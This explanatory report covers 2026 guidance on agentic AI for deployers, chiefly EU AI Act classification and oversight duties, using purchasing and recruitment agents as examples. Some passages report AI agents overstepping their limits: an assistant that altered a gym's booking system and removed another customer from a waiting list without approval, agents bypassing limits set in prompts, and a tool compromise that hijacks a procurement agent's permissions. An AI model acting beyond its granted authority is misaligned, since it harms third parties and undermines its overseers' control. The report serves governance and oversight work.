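# What current government and industry guidance on agentic AI requires of deployers

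## Agents, deployers and the force of different rules

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions over several steps towards a goal a user has set. For example, an agent with access to a browser and a company account can order the cheapest printer paper, while a chatbot built on the same model can only describe it. Businesses already use agents to write code, answer customers and process routine paperwork, largely because nobody has to direct each step. But without that direction, an agent may pay a supplier or delete a record by mistake before anyone notices.

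During 2026, governments, security agencies and regulators published a good deal of guidance for organisations that use agents. This added to the EU AI Act of 2024, a statute that covers AI systems in general. These texts share most of their vocabulary but differ widely in legal force. A company that reads them as one body of rules will misjudge which parts are legally binding, and treating law as advice is the more expensive mistake.

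### What counts as an agent, and who answers for it

The definition above follows the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which acknowledges that there is no consensus on one. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, as reproduced in oneM2M's *Agentic AI*, has a broader definition: an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. This arguably includes a thermostat. The phrase "agentic AI" is also used inconsistently. According to *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026), the OECD generally reserves it for systems of several coordinated agents. IMDA also applies it to single agents, as do the six security agencies behind the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026).

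The dispute matters less for companies in the EU. The European Commission notes in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the Act does not define AI agents or give them their own category. But the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) are broad enough to cover agents, so a company gains nothing by arguing that its product is only an assistant. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

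Several organisations are usually involved in building and running one agent. The model developer trains the model. A platform company supplies the software that runs the agent, which passes instructions to the model and carries out or blocks the actions the model requests. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which is responsible for signals intelligence and cyber security, calls this software a harness and cites test results in which a well-engineered harness mattered as much to capability as the model did. A system provider uses the model and platform to build a product for a particular purpose, such as a purchasing assistant. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent under its own authority, whether it built the agent or bought it. The end user is the person who gives the agent a task or works with the result.

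One company can hold several of these roles. For example, a firm that builds an agent for its own staff is both system provider and deployer. The AI Act distinguishes fewer roles. Its definition of "provider", reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, covers developers of both models and systems.

When something goes wrong, each of the many parties involved can blame the others. The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, calls this the "many hands" problem. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* reports that the DRCF sees a role for model providers in monitoring and emergency controls, for system providers in adapting those tools to the setting, and for deployers in maintaining oversight while the agent runs. But "my agent did it" will not be a defence before any UK regulator.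 The law firm Ashurst concludes that companies should map their suppliers and divide responsibility among them by contract. That seems right, but a contract that shifts the cost of a failure to a supplier will not usually shift the deployer's own legal duty.

### Two agents in one company

A company in the EU might run two agents. One buys office supplies, comparing offers and placing orders of up to EUR 500 each, to a total of EUR 20,000 a month. The other ranks 3,000 job applications.

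The purchasing agent repeatedly commits the company's money to outsiders, and its work has no natural end. The company can measure its errors and return most of what it should not have bought. The ranking agent buys nothing and finishes when it has ranked every applicant. Its errors affect applicants, who may never learn why they were ranked 2,900th, and a spending cap would not catch those errors. The difference also matters legally. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment among the fields in which the AI Act's strictest duties apply from 2 December 2027.

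### Scope, budget and stopping

If a person sets an agent's goal and boundaries but not its steps, the boundaries are the main control on what it does. A scope limit restricts the tools, data, systems and kinds of action open to the agent. For example, it might confine the agent to one catalogue, or let it read a database but not change it. A budget limit puts a numerical cap on the agent's money, computation, steps or running time. The purchasing agent needs both of its caps because a limit of EUR 500 per order would, by itself, allow any number of orders.

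A stopping condition is a preset point at which an agent ends its work by itself, such as the last application in the pile or the hundredth step. A budget limit, such as a cap on steps, is also a stopping condition if the agent shuts down on reaching it. But a spending cap may only block payments. Once the purchasing agent has used up its EUR 20,000, the payment system may refuse further orders while the agent keeps searching catalogues and retrying all night, adding to the company's computing bill. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a failure of this kind, in which agents keep replanning and handing vague subtasks to one another until the extra tool calls strain the whole system.

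A stop control lets a person or a monitoring system halt an agent that is still running. Unlike a stopping condition, which works with nobody watching but only in circumstances that somebody foresaw, a stop control can deal with unforeseen problems if a person or monitor catches them in time. There may often be little time. The DRCF's *The future of agentic AI* describes agents that compare offers, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously, and a stop button is not much use at that speed.

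Most advice on scope starts from least privilege, the security principle of giving a user or program only the access its task needs. A calendar assistant breaks this principle if it can read everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking. The six agencies also describe a case similar to the purchasing agent. For convenience, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all the agent's permissions, including those to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Tighter permissions would have greatly limited what the attacker could do, though they would not have prevented the compromise.

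An approval checkpoint is a point in a workflow where the agent must wait for a person's consent, for example before a payment above a set amount. Its weakness is that the person may not check carefully. IMDA warns of automation bias, people's tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has worked well. A recruiter who has agreed with the first 400 rankings will probably not check the next one closely.

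### From statute to advice

A statute has the most force. Deployers can be fined for breaching the AI Act, and they cannot opt out of it. The amended Act has been in force since 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), but its duties for high-risk systems, the categories with the strictest rules short of a ban, start to apply only in December 2027. The numbered recitals at the front of the statute give the legislature's reasons. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that they do not bind on their own, but that courts and authorities read the articles in their light. The Commission's guidelines on what counts as an AI system are not binding either, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur points out.

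In November 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its expectations for agentic AI in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The page is not legislation, but it rests on duties that already bind regulated firms, so a firm that ignores it risks breaching those duties. For example, some agent products may need the FCA's authorisation from the day they launch, as Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. The regulator also reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

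Contract terms bind the parties that agreed to them and can be stricter than the law. If one party breaks them, the other can claim damages or end the service. A certifiable standard has slightly less force. ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, is voluntary, but a company that wants the certificate must satisfy an auditor, and a large customer may require the certificate.

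Voluntary guidance carries no penalty of its own. Examples include Singapore's framework, the security agencies' advice and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) says in its annual threat report that it "is not a regulator" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Australia's spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets*). Such guidance can still gain force from other sources, most simply from a contract that requires a supplier to follow it.

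The verb in a rule helps show how binding it is. In the articles of a statute, "shall" marks a duty. In a standard, it marks a requirement that only those claiming conformity must meet. "Should" marks a recommendation. An organisation that "should consider" a measure has followed the guidance if it thinks about the measure and decides against it.

Outside statutes and standards, the choice of verb is a weak clue to how binding a rule is. The six security agencies use firm wording, "never granting it broad or unrestricted access", but they only "recommend" this. IMDA's summary uses "could" for limiting an agent's access to tools, while the body of the framework uses "should consider". For approval checkpoints, the wording is "should consider" at the start of one chapter and "should" a few pages later. It would be a mistake to base a compliance argument on differences like these.

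The words after "shall" in a statute also matter. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, describes the Act as previously obliging providers and deployers to ensure the AI literacy of their staff. They must now take measures to support the development of that literacy. Both versions are binding, but the second is much easier to meet.

### Legal force and technical enforcement

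Whether a limit binds the company is separate from whether it constrains the agent. The software running the agent enforces a platform limit whatever the model tries to do. An instruction in the agent's prompt is weaker because the model may fail to follow it. IMDA therefore prefers access controls that stop an agent from calling a tool over a prompt that tells it not to, and warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" limits set in a prompt.

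Suppose the company's contract with its bank forbids purchases from certain sellers, and the company enforces the ban only by writing it into the purchasing agent's instructions. The ban fully binds the company, but it restrains the agent only to the extent that the model follows its instructions. If the platform cuts off every run after 100 steps, the agent cannot exceed that limit, even if no law requires it. The company may raise the limit to 10,000 if the platform lets customers change the setting. The EUR 500 cap on orders is the company's own policy and has no legal force unless a contract or a regulator gives it some, so it depends on whatever software checks the order.

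A small incident in Australia shows what happens when that check is missing or too weak. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The agent altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and took another customer off a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it.

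### The main texts

Three more UK texts appeared in 2026. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) issued practical steps for businesses on 9 March (Lewis Silkin, *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI*, 2026). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice in August, after several incidents of unsanctioned behaviour by AI models (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). In October the four DRCF regulators explained how existing law applies to personal AI agents, in *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). The date below for *Careful adoption* is that of the American release, which the NSA (2026) announced.

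| Text | Issuer | Date | Addressee | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, as amended | European Union | In force 1 August 2024; amendment in force 27 July 2026 | Providers, deployers and others in the supply chain | Statute; duties apply in stages |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | January 2023 | Organisations that develop or use AI | Voluntary |
| *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, version 1.5 | IMDA | 20 May 2026, updated 5 June | Organisations deploying agents, built or bought | Voluntary |
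| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies | 30 April 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure, industry | Advice |
| Interim advice on agents | UK NCSC | 20 August 2026 | Organisations building or operating agents | Advice, until formal guidance replaces it |
| Guidance on agentic AI | UK CMA | 9 March 2026 | Businesses deploying agents | Guidance; existing consumer law binds |
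| Joint statement on personal AI agents | DRCF members | 30 October 2026 | People and businesses in the UK | Statement; existing law binds |
| *Our approach to Agentic AI* | FCA | 23 November 2026 | Financial firms, technology providers, social media platforms | Expectations; existing duties bind |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | December 2023 | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Certifiable standard |

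## Working out whether the EU AI Act applies to an agent

The EU AI Act covers nearly every agent that a company in the EU uses, but for most agents it imposes few duties. The heavier duties apply to high-risk systems. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it is for, and hardly at all on how independently it acts or how much money it can spend.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers and deployers have many duties. Systems at the third level have only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI. The rest have no specific duties. A company should check the bans first because no safeguard makes a banned practice lawful. The Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation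 and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents. The ranking agent could also violate the ban on emotion recognition at work if it inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews.

Being based outside the EU rarely exempts a deployer from the Act. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to deployers in the EU and to deployers elsewhere whose system produces output for use in the EU. The Act therefore covers a Chicago firm that uses an agent to rank applicants for its Paris office. Someone who uses an agent to book a private holiday does not have a deployer's duties.

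### The guidelines are still a draft

Most of the detail on classification comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The Commission was due to publish them by 2 February but delayed them to incorporate stakeholder comments, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). It then extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July, and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). No final version had appeared by early December.

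Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, in *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems*, expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach. A company that departs from the draft should write down its reasons.

### AI system, provider and deployer

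The first step is to check whether the agent is an AI system. Under Article 3, an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent meets every part of this definition. The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" covers both an agent that asks for confirmation before each action and one that never asks. That fits the Commission's preliminary view that agents need no separate category. Both example agents clearly meet the definition. A script that reorders paper whenever stock falls below ten boxes probably would not, because it applies a rule that a person wrote and infers nothing.

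Under the Act, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use", so a company that never sells software can still be a provider.

If the company bought the ranking agent from a software vendor, the vendor is that agent's provider and the company is its deployer. If the company built the purchasing agent itself on another developer's general-purpose model, the company is both provider and deployer of that agent. The model's developer has separate duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. As Nannini and colleagues explain, the law treats the model and the agent as two different objects, so building an agent on a model does not by itself make the company responsible for the model.

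### Intended purpose and the agent that can do anything

Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider has to classify the system before putting it on the market, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. Adding a human reviewer does not change the intended purpose, so an agent meant to rank job applicants still has that purpose even if recruiters make every final decision.

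This test works well for a product with one job, but many agents have no fixed job. An office agent that reads email, searches files and edits spreadsheets can both summarise meetings and sort CVs, and its vendor may not have planned for either use.

If a vendor presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A clause in the terms of service that rules out screening job candidates will not help a vendor whose advertisements show the product doing it. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) likewise warns providers against relying on broad disclaimers or generic contractual exclusions.

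The Commission's draft seems to go further than the Act. The Act ties intended purpose to what the provider has specified, and separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose. The draft blurs this distinction by using foreseeability to help determine the intended purpose. Read literally, it would make a great many general office agents high-risk and hold their vendors responsible for uses they never advertised. The final version may soften this.

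Vendors can clearly exclude recruitment, credit scoring and the other listed uses in all their materials, which moves the risk to their customers.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

Article 25 makes a deployer the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties, in three situations:

- The deployer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
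- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Only the rule on rebranding lets a contract allocate the duties differently, as the wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 25* shows. A company that plans to sell or run the vendor's ranking agent under its own brand should therefore read its contract first.

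A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee in its original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. This definition is hard to apply to agents because a company may connect a new tool, the vendor may replace the underlying model, or the agent may behave differently as its memory fills up. Nannini and colleagues list distinguishing expected adaptation from substantial modification as one of the compliance problems specific to agents.

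An ordinary company is more likely to become a provider by accident through a change of purpose. Suppose an HR employee uploads 3,000 CVs to an office agent and asks for a ranking, although the vendor has clearly ruled out recruitment. The company has arguably changed the agent's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system, without writing any code. The upload could also be seen as one employee misusing the product without changing its purpose. The Commission plans to address such questions in separate guidelines on Article 25, which its AI Office was still developing in June, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). Until they appear, it is safer to assume that the company does become the provider. Blocking the office agent's access to applicant files is far less burdensome than taking on a provider's duties.

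### The two routes into the high-risk category

Under the first route, Annex I, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. Under the 2026 amendment, systems used solely for convenience, service efficiency or similar purposes no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that books routine cleaning for a hospital's scanners would probably fall outside this route, but one that adjusts the radiation dose would not.

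The amendment also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where little of the Act applies directly, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. AI in a factory machine now comes mainly under machinery law. Neither example agent is part of a regulated product, so this route does not apply to them.

The second route is Annex III. It names eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
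- education
- employment
- essential services, including credit
- law enforcement
- migration
- justice and democratic processes

Within each of these areas, only the specific uses listed count. For example, an agent that explains company policies to new staff is used in HR, but the European Commission places it outside the recruitment category because it has no influence on who gets hired.

The annex clearly covers the ranking agent. Point 4(a) includes systems for recruiting or selecting people, such as those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The Commission's examples include a tool that scores CVs and produces lists such as "top 5 candidates". That tool is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its rankings are a primary input to their decisions.

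### The exception in Article 6(3)

A system with a listed use can still escape if it does not materially influence decisions. It must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
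- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The provider judges for itself whether the high-risk rules apply to its system, but it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission encourages deployers to check the database before they buy. If an authority later finds that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules, the authority can penalize the provider.

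The exception does not cover any system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work.

In the European Commission's view, several recruitment tools qualify for the exception, including one that schedules interviews, one that organises CVs in a searchable database and one that confirms an applicant's bar membership. The ranking agent does not qualify, because the Commission regards ranking as more than a narrow procedural task and a recommendation on an individual case as more than a preparatory one. The agent also profiles applicants, which would rule out the exception by itself.

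A vendor might try to avoid this result by splitting the work between agents. One could extract data from CVs, a second check qualifications, a third compare each applicant with the job description and a fourth invite the best to interview. The first two tasks look procedural on their own. But the Commission would assess the agents as one system if their combined output materially influences decisions about individuals, and it expressly extends this to agentic systems that work through linked actions. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons welcomes this as a "particularly helpful signal".

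The draft is less clear about how far this goes. Paragraph 76 leaves the exception open to procedural functions that are genuinely separable from the high-risk system. Paragraph 90 appears to deny it to any system that is part of an agentic system. It cites paragraph 72 in support, but that paragraph is about something else, and the intended reference must be paragraph 75. An interview scheduler that only receives names after the recruiters have chosen them should remain exempt. If the scheduler also decides who gets the early slots based on the scores, the case for exemption is much weaker.

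### Why the purchasing agent may fall outside

Buying paper and toner is not among the uses in Annex III, so the purchasing agent is not high-risk and does not need the exception. Nannini and colleagues similarly class agents that process invoices and trigger payments as high-risk only if the agents assess creditworthiness. The classification does not depend on the size of the orders, so it would stay the same if the company raised the limit from EUR 500 to EUR 500,000.

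The answer can change if the agent starts to judge people. Point 4(a) also covers the selection of self-employed workers, and Annex III treats a sole trader as a natural person, unlike a company. Suppose the company also lets its agent hire freelance designers. The European Commission says in a footnote that a system for evaluating tenders is not high-risk merely because a self-employed person might submit one, as long as the system in practice evaluates the proposal and not the person. Comparing three quotes for a logo by price and delivery date should therefore not be high-risk. Ranking designers by their career history and customer ratings probably is, because the Commission lists as high-risk a platform that ranks self-employed service providers.

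Credit checks raise a similar problem. The agent might examine a corporate supplier's balance sheet before paying a deposit. If it examined a sole trader's personal finances instead, the agent could fall under the point on creditworthiness.

Limiting an agent's scope therefore affects how the Act applies to it as well as how it behaves. If the company documents the agent's purpose as buying goods from an approved catalogue, and gives it no way to hire anyone, the company has a good case that the high-risk rules do not apply. The Act's other rules do not cap what the agent spends.

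### Whether the Act suits agents

Critics argue that the Act was designed for a different kind of technology. Legal scholars whose work Nannini and colleagues review say it assumes a distinct product with a stable level of risk and fixed roles for the parties, whereas agents adapt, delegate work and act through chains of tools. Nugteren, in a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, is concerned with how agents interact, and cites an episode in which algorithms briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value although no single system had malfunctioned. The Commission's rule on combined systems would not help much in such a case, because it concerns components set up to serve a common high-risk purpose.

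Nannini and colleagues are among those who reply that the Act regulates systems, not architectures. Legislators defined AI systems by function so that they would not have to amend the definition for each new design.

This is a good answer to whether the Act covers agents, but a weaker answer to the complaint about fit, because the Act covers the purchasing agent without regulating its spending. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, and the criteria in Article 7 include how autonomously a system acts and how easily people can reverse the outcome. But it can only add uses within the eight existing areas, and only where they threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. A company wasting its own money threatens none of these. Leaving out such losses makes some sense, since the company already has a reason to limit its agent, but that reasoning is weaker when the losses fall on suppliers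 or customers.

### What applies when

The amending regulation, signed on 8 July 2026, delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It kept the rules already in force. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply | Effect on the two agents |
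|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans | Both must avoid banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models | Falls on the model developers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency | Matters if an agent deals directly with people, such as applicants or a supplier's sales staff |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material; a transparency rule for older content-generating systems | Little or none |
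| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties under Annex III | Applies to the ranking agent |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties under Annex I | None |

The delay happened partly because the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

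A ranking agent that a company already uses may be exempt from the Act's high-risk rules. The rules apply to high-risk systems that were in service before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The European Commission's draft guidelines give the cut-off as 2 August 2026, but they predate the amending regulation, so a company should check the date in the amended Act before relying on it. To keep the exemption, the company would also have to avoid significant changes to the agent's design, which is difficult when the vendor may replace the underlying model every few months.

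## Meeting the EU AI Act's duties for a high-risk agent

Of the company's two agents, only the one that ranks job applicants is high-risk, so only that one has to meet the duties that start on 2 December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, that date also appears to be the cut-off for the exemption for systems already in service. Most of the duties come from Article 14, which governs how the vendor designs the agent for human oversight, and Article 26, which governs how the company uses it.

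There is little official guidance on these duties. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave the duties to later guidelines. The amended Act requires the Commission to cover Article 26 in those later guidelines. Until they are published, a company has to work from the Act's articles.

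Recruitment agents often do more than rank applicants, and the taxonomy of common agents by Nannini and colleagues also lists scheduling interviews, drafting rejection emails and holding first screening conversations by chat. Suppose the company bought its agent from a vendor, and the agent ranks 3,000 applicants, books interviews for the top 50 and writes rejections to the other 2,950.

### What the vendor has to make possible

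The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must be in proportion to those risks, the system's autonomy and the context, so an agent that sends rejections by itself needs stronger controls than one that only drafts them.

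Article 14(4) lists five things the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Under point (a), overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. If the vendor knows its agent handles career breaks badly, the recruiters need to know too. They also need some way to watch the agent as it runs, because a finished list of 3,000 names shows little about how the agent produced it.

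Point (b) requires that recruiters be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations, such as a ranking, for people to decide on. This requirement is weak because a person can know about a bias and still have it, and a vendor could argue that a warning on the screen is enough. A better design would have recruiters record their own view of a CV before they see the agent's score.

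Under point (c), overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. The applicant in 2,900th place may be plainly unsuitable, or may have scored only slightly lower than the one in 500th place. Overseers cannot tell which from the rank alone, so the vendor should supply the scores and some explanation of them.

Point (d) requires that recruiters be able to leave the agent out of a particular case, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They can easily override a ranking by moving an applicant up. Actions are harder to reverse, because recruiters can't unsend a rejection email, and correcting it later does little for the applicant if someone else already has the job. Recruiters can therefore override the emails only if the agent waits for approval before sending them.

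Point (e) requires that overseers be able to intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state. For a factory robot, it usually means standing still. But a recruitment agent that stops halfway through its emails may have rejected 1,400 applicants, left 1,550 without an answer and filled a calendar with unconfirmed interviews. In a reasonable safe state, this agent would send nothing more, pass on no partial ranking and leave a list of every action it had taken.

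Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision, except in remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. A vendor could therefore comply with an agent that ranks all 3,000 applicants without pausing, provided that recruiters can follow what it is doing, override it and stop it. Rejecting applicants with no human involvement is still risky, because Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 among the rules that recruitment agents trigger.

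### How the design rules reach the company

The vendor can meet Article 14 by building oversight measures into the agent, identifying measures for the deployer to carry out, or doing both. If it assigns measures to the deployer, its instructions might, for example, require the deployer to have a trained recruiter review the top 50 applicants and a random sample of 100 others before any email goes out.

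Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the system's instructions for use, so the review of 150 applicants becomes the company's legal duty. Article 26(3) lets the company organise its own staff and resources, so it can choose which recruiters do the review, but the review must happen even when they are busy.

A company should therefore read the instructions before it buys. A vendor that wants to limit its exposure has a reason to include demanding oversight measures, and a customer without enough recruiters to carry them out would be in breach as soon as it started using the system.

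If the company built the ranking agent itself, it would have to meet Article 14 directly, along with the other provider duties in Article 16, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces. These include a quality management system, technical documentation, a conformity assessment, a CE marking and registration. The company would not need an outside assessor, because biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that involve one. The amendment added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act, but only in a list of codes describing what outside assessors are qualified to assess.

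### Instructions, overseers and input data

The deployer's first duty on the European Commission's *Article 26* page is to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that the company follows the system's instructions for use. A memo telling recruiters not to use the agent for promotions is an organisational measure, and a permission setting that keeps the agent out of personnel files is a technical one. A company that relied on the memo when the setting was available would have a weak defence if the agent later ranked the company's own staff.

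The company must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is stricter than the amended duty on AI literacy, which sets no minimum level. Authority means at least that a recruiter can overrule the agent without first persuading a manager. Support presumably includes enough time. At two minutes per CV, checking all 3,000 applications would take 100 hours, so giving one recruiter an afternoon is not enough unless the instructions call only for checking a sample.

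The company must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the agent's purpose. It controls the job description, the criteria and any examples of past successful hires it supplies, but not who applies. If nearly all of those past hires are men from two universities, the examples are probably not representative enough.

The Act's definition of input data, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, also includes data that a system acquires directly. If the ranking agent can search the web, an applicant's old social media posts may become part of its input. The company controls that input when it can decide which sources the agent may open, so blocking web searches both limits the agent's scope and helps the company comply with the duty on input data.

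### Monitoring, suspending and reporting

The company must monitor the agent according to the vendor's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use of the agent and, without undue delay, inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act).

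Suppose that in the third week a recruiter notices that hardly any applicants over 50 have reached the top 500. The company should suspend the agent without waiting for proof of discrimination, even though there may be an innocent explanation, because the threshold for suspension is only a reason to consider that there may be a risk.

If the company then establishes that the agent did discriminate by age, it probably has a serious incident as well. The Act's definition covers serious harm to health, property or the environment and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers any infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and EU law prohibits age discrimination in employment. The company must immediately inform the vendor first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the vendor, Article 73's reporting rules for providers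 apply to the company instead.

To look for some kinds of bias, the company would need data on applicants' ethnicity or health, which data protection law normally stops it from using. The new Article 4a allows deployers to process such data for detecting and correcting bias, but only where it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. The company must also restrict access to the data and delete them afterwards. The article expressly creates no duty to look for bias. That leaves the company with an incentive not to check, because it might find a reason to suspend its agent. The vendor can remove the incentive by making bias checks part of the monitoring instructions.

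### Logs

The company must keep the automatically generated agent logs it controls for at least six months, or longer if appropriate to the agent's purpose. Other law, particularly on data protection, can set a different period. Six months may be too short for recruitment if rejected applicants have longer to bring a discrimination claim under national law.

The duty to keep logs covers only those the agent already produces. If the agent records final scores but not the searches and intermediate notes behind them, the company may be unable to explain a ranking even if it keeps every log. Vendors often host agents on their own servers, and must then keep the logs under their control. The company should check before the first run that it can get those logs from the vendor.

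### Telling staff and applicants

Employers must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. For the ranking agent, the affected workers are most obviously employees who apply for an internal vacancy. The company must also follow any national procedures for informing staff. EU countries may keep or introduce laws that protect workers better than the Act does.

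Article 26(11) separately protects external job applicants. It requires a deployer whose Annex III system makes or assists decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to its use. The article does not prescribe a form, so a sentence in the job advertisement may be enough, though repeating it on the application page would be better.

Article 86, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, gives a rejected applicant the right to a clear explanation from the company of the agent's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the applicant must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Telling an applicant only that the system ranked them 2,900th would not be a meaningful explanation. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. An applicant who suspects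 a breach of the Act can also complain to the market surveillance authority.

The disclosure rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026 and also cover agents that are not high-risk. Providers must inform people that they are interacting with an AI system and add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. Deployers must tell people about deepfakes, AI-generated publications on matters of public interest, and any use of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. If the ranking agent held first interviews by chat, the vendor would have to make sure applicants knew they were talking to an AI.

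Article 26 also requires the company to use the vendor's information when it carries out a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, and to cooperate with the authorities. A public authority must also register its use of the system, and must not use a system that is missing from the EU database.

### The fundamental-rights assessment

Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of systems that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. It does not apply to an ordinary private employer.

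A city council would therefore need to carry out this assessment before using the ranking agent, but a furniture manufacturer would not. The duty is less clear for private schools and clinics. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page lists education, healthcare, social services and housing among the areas in which private organisations may provide public services. Article 27 applies based on the type of organisation, even if the system is not part of the public service it provides, so a private school that uses the agent to hire teachers should probably carry out the assessment.

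The assessment has six parts:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- the period and frequency of use
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the human oversight measures
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints

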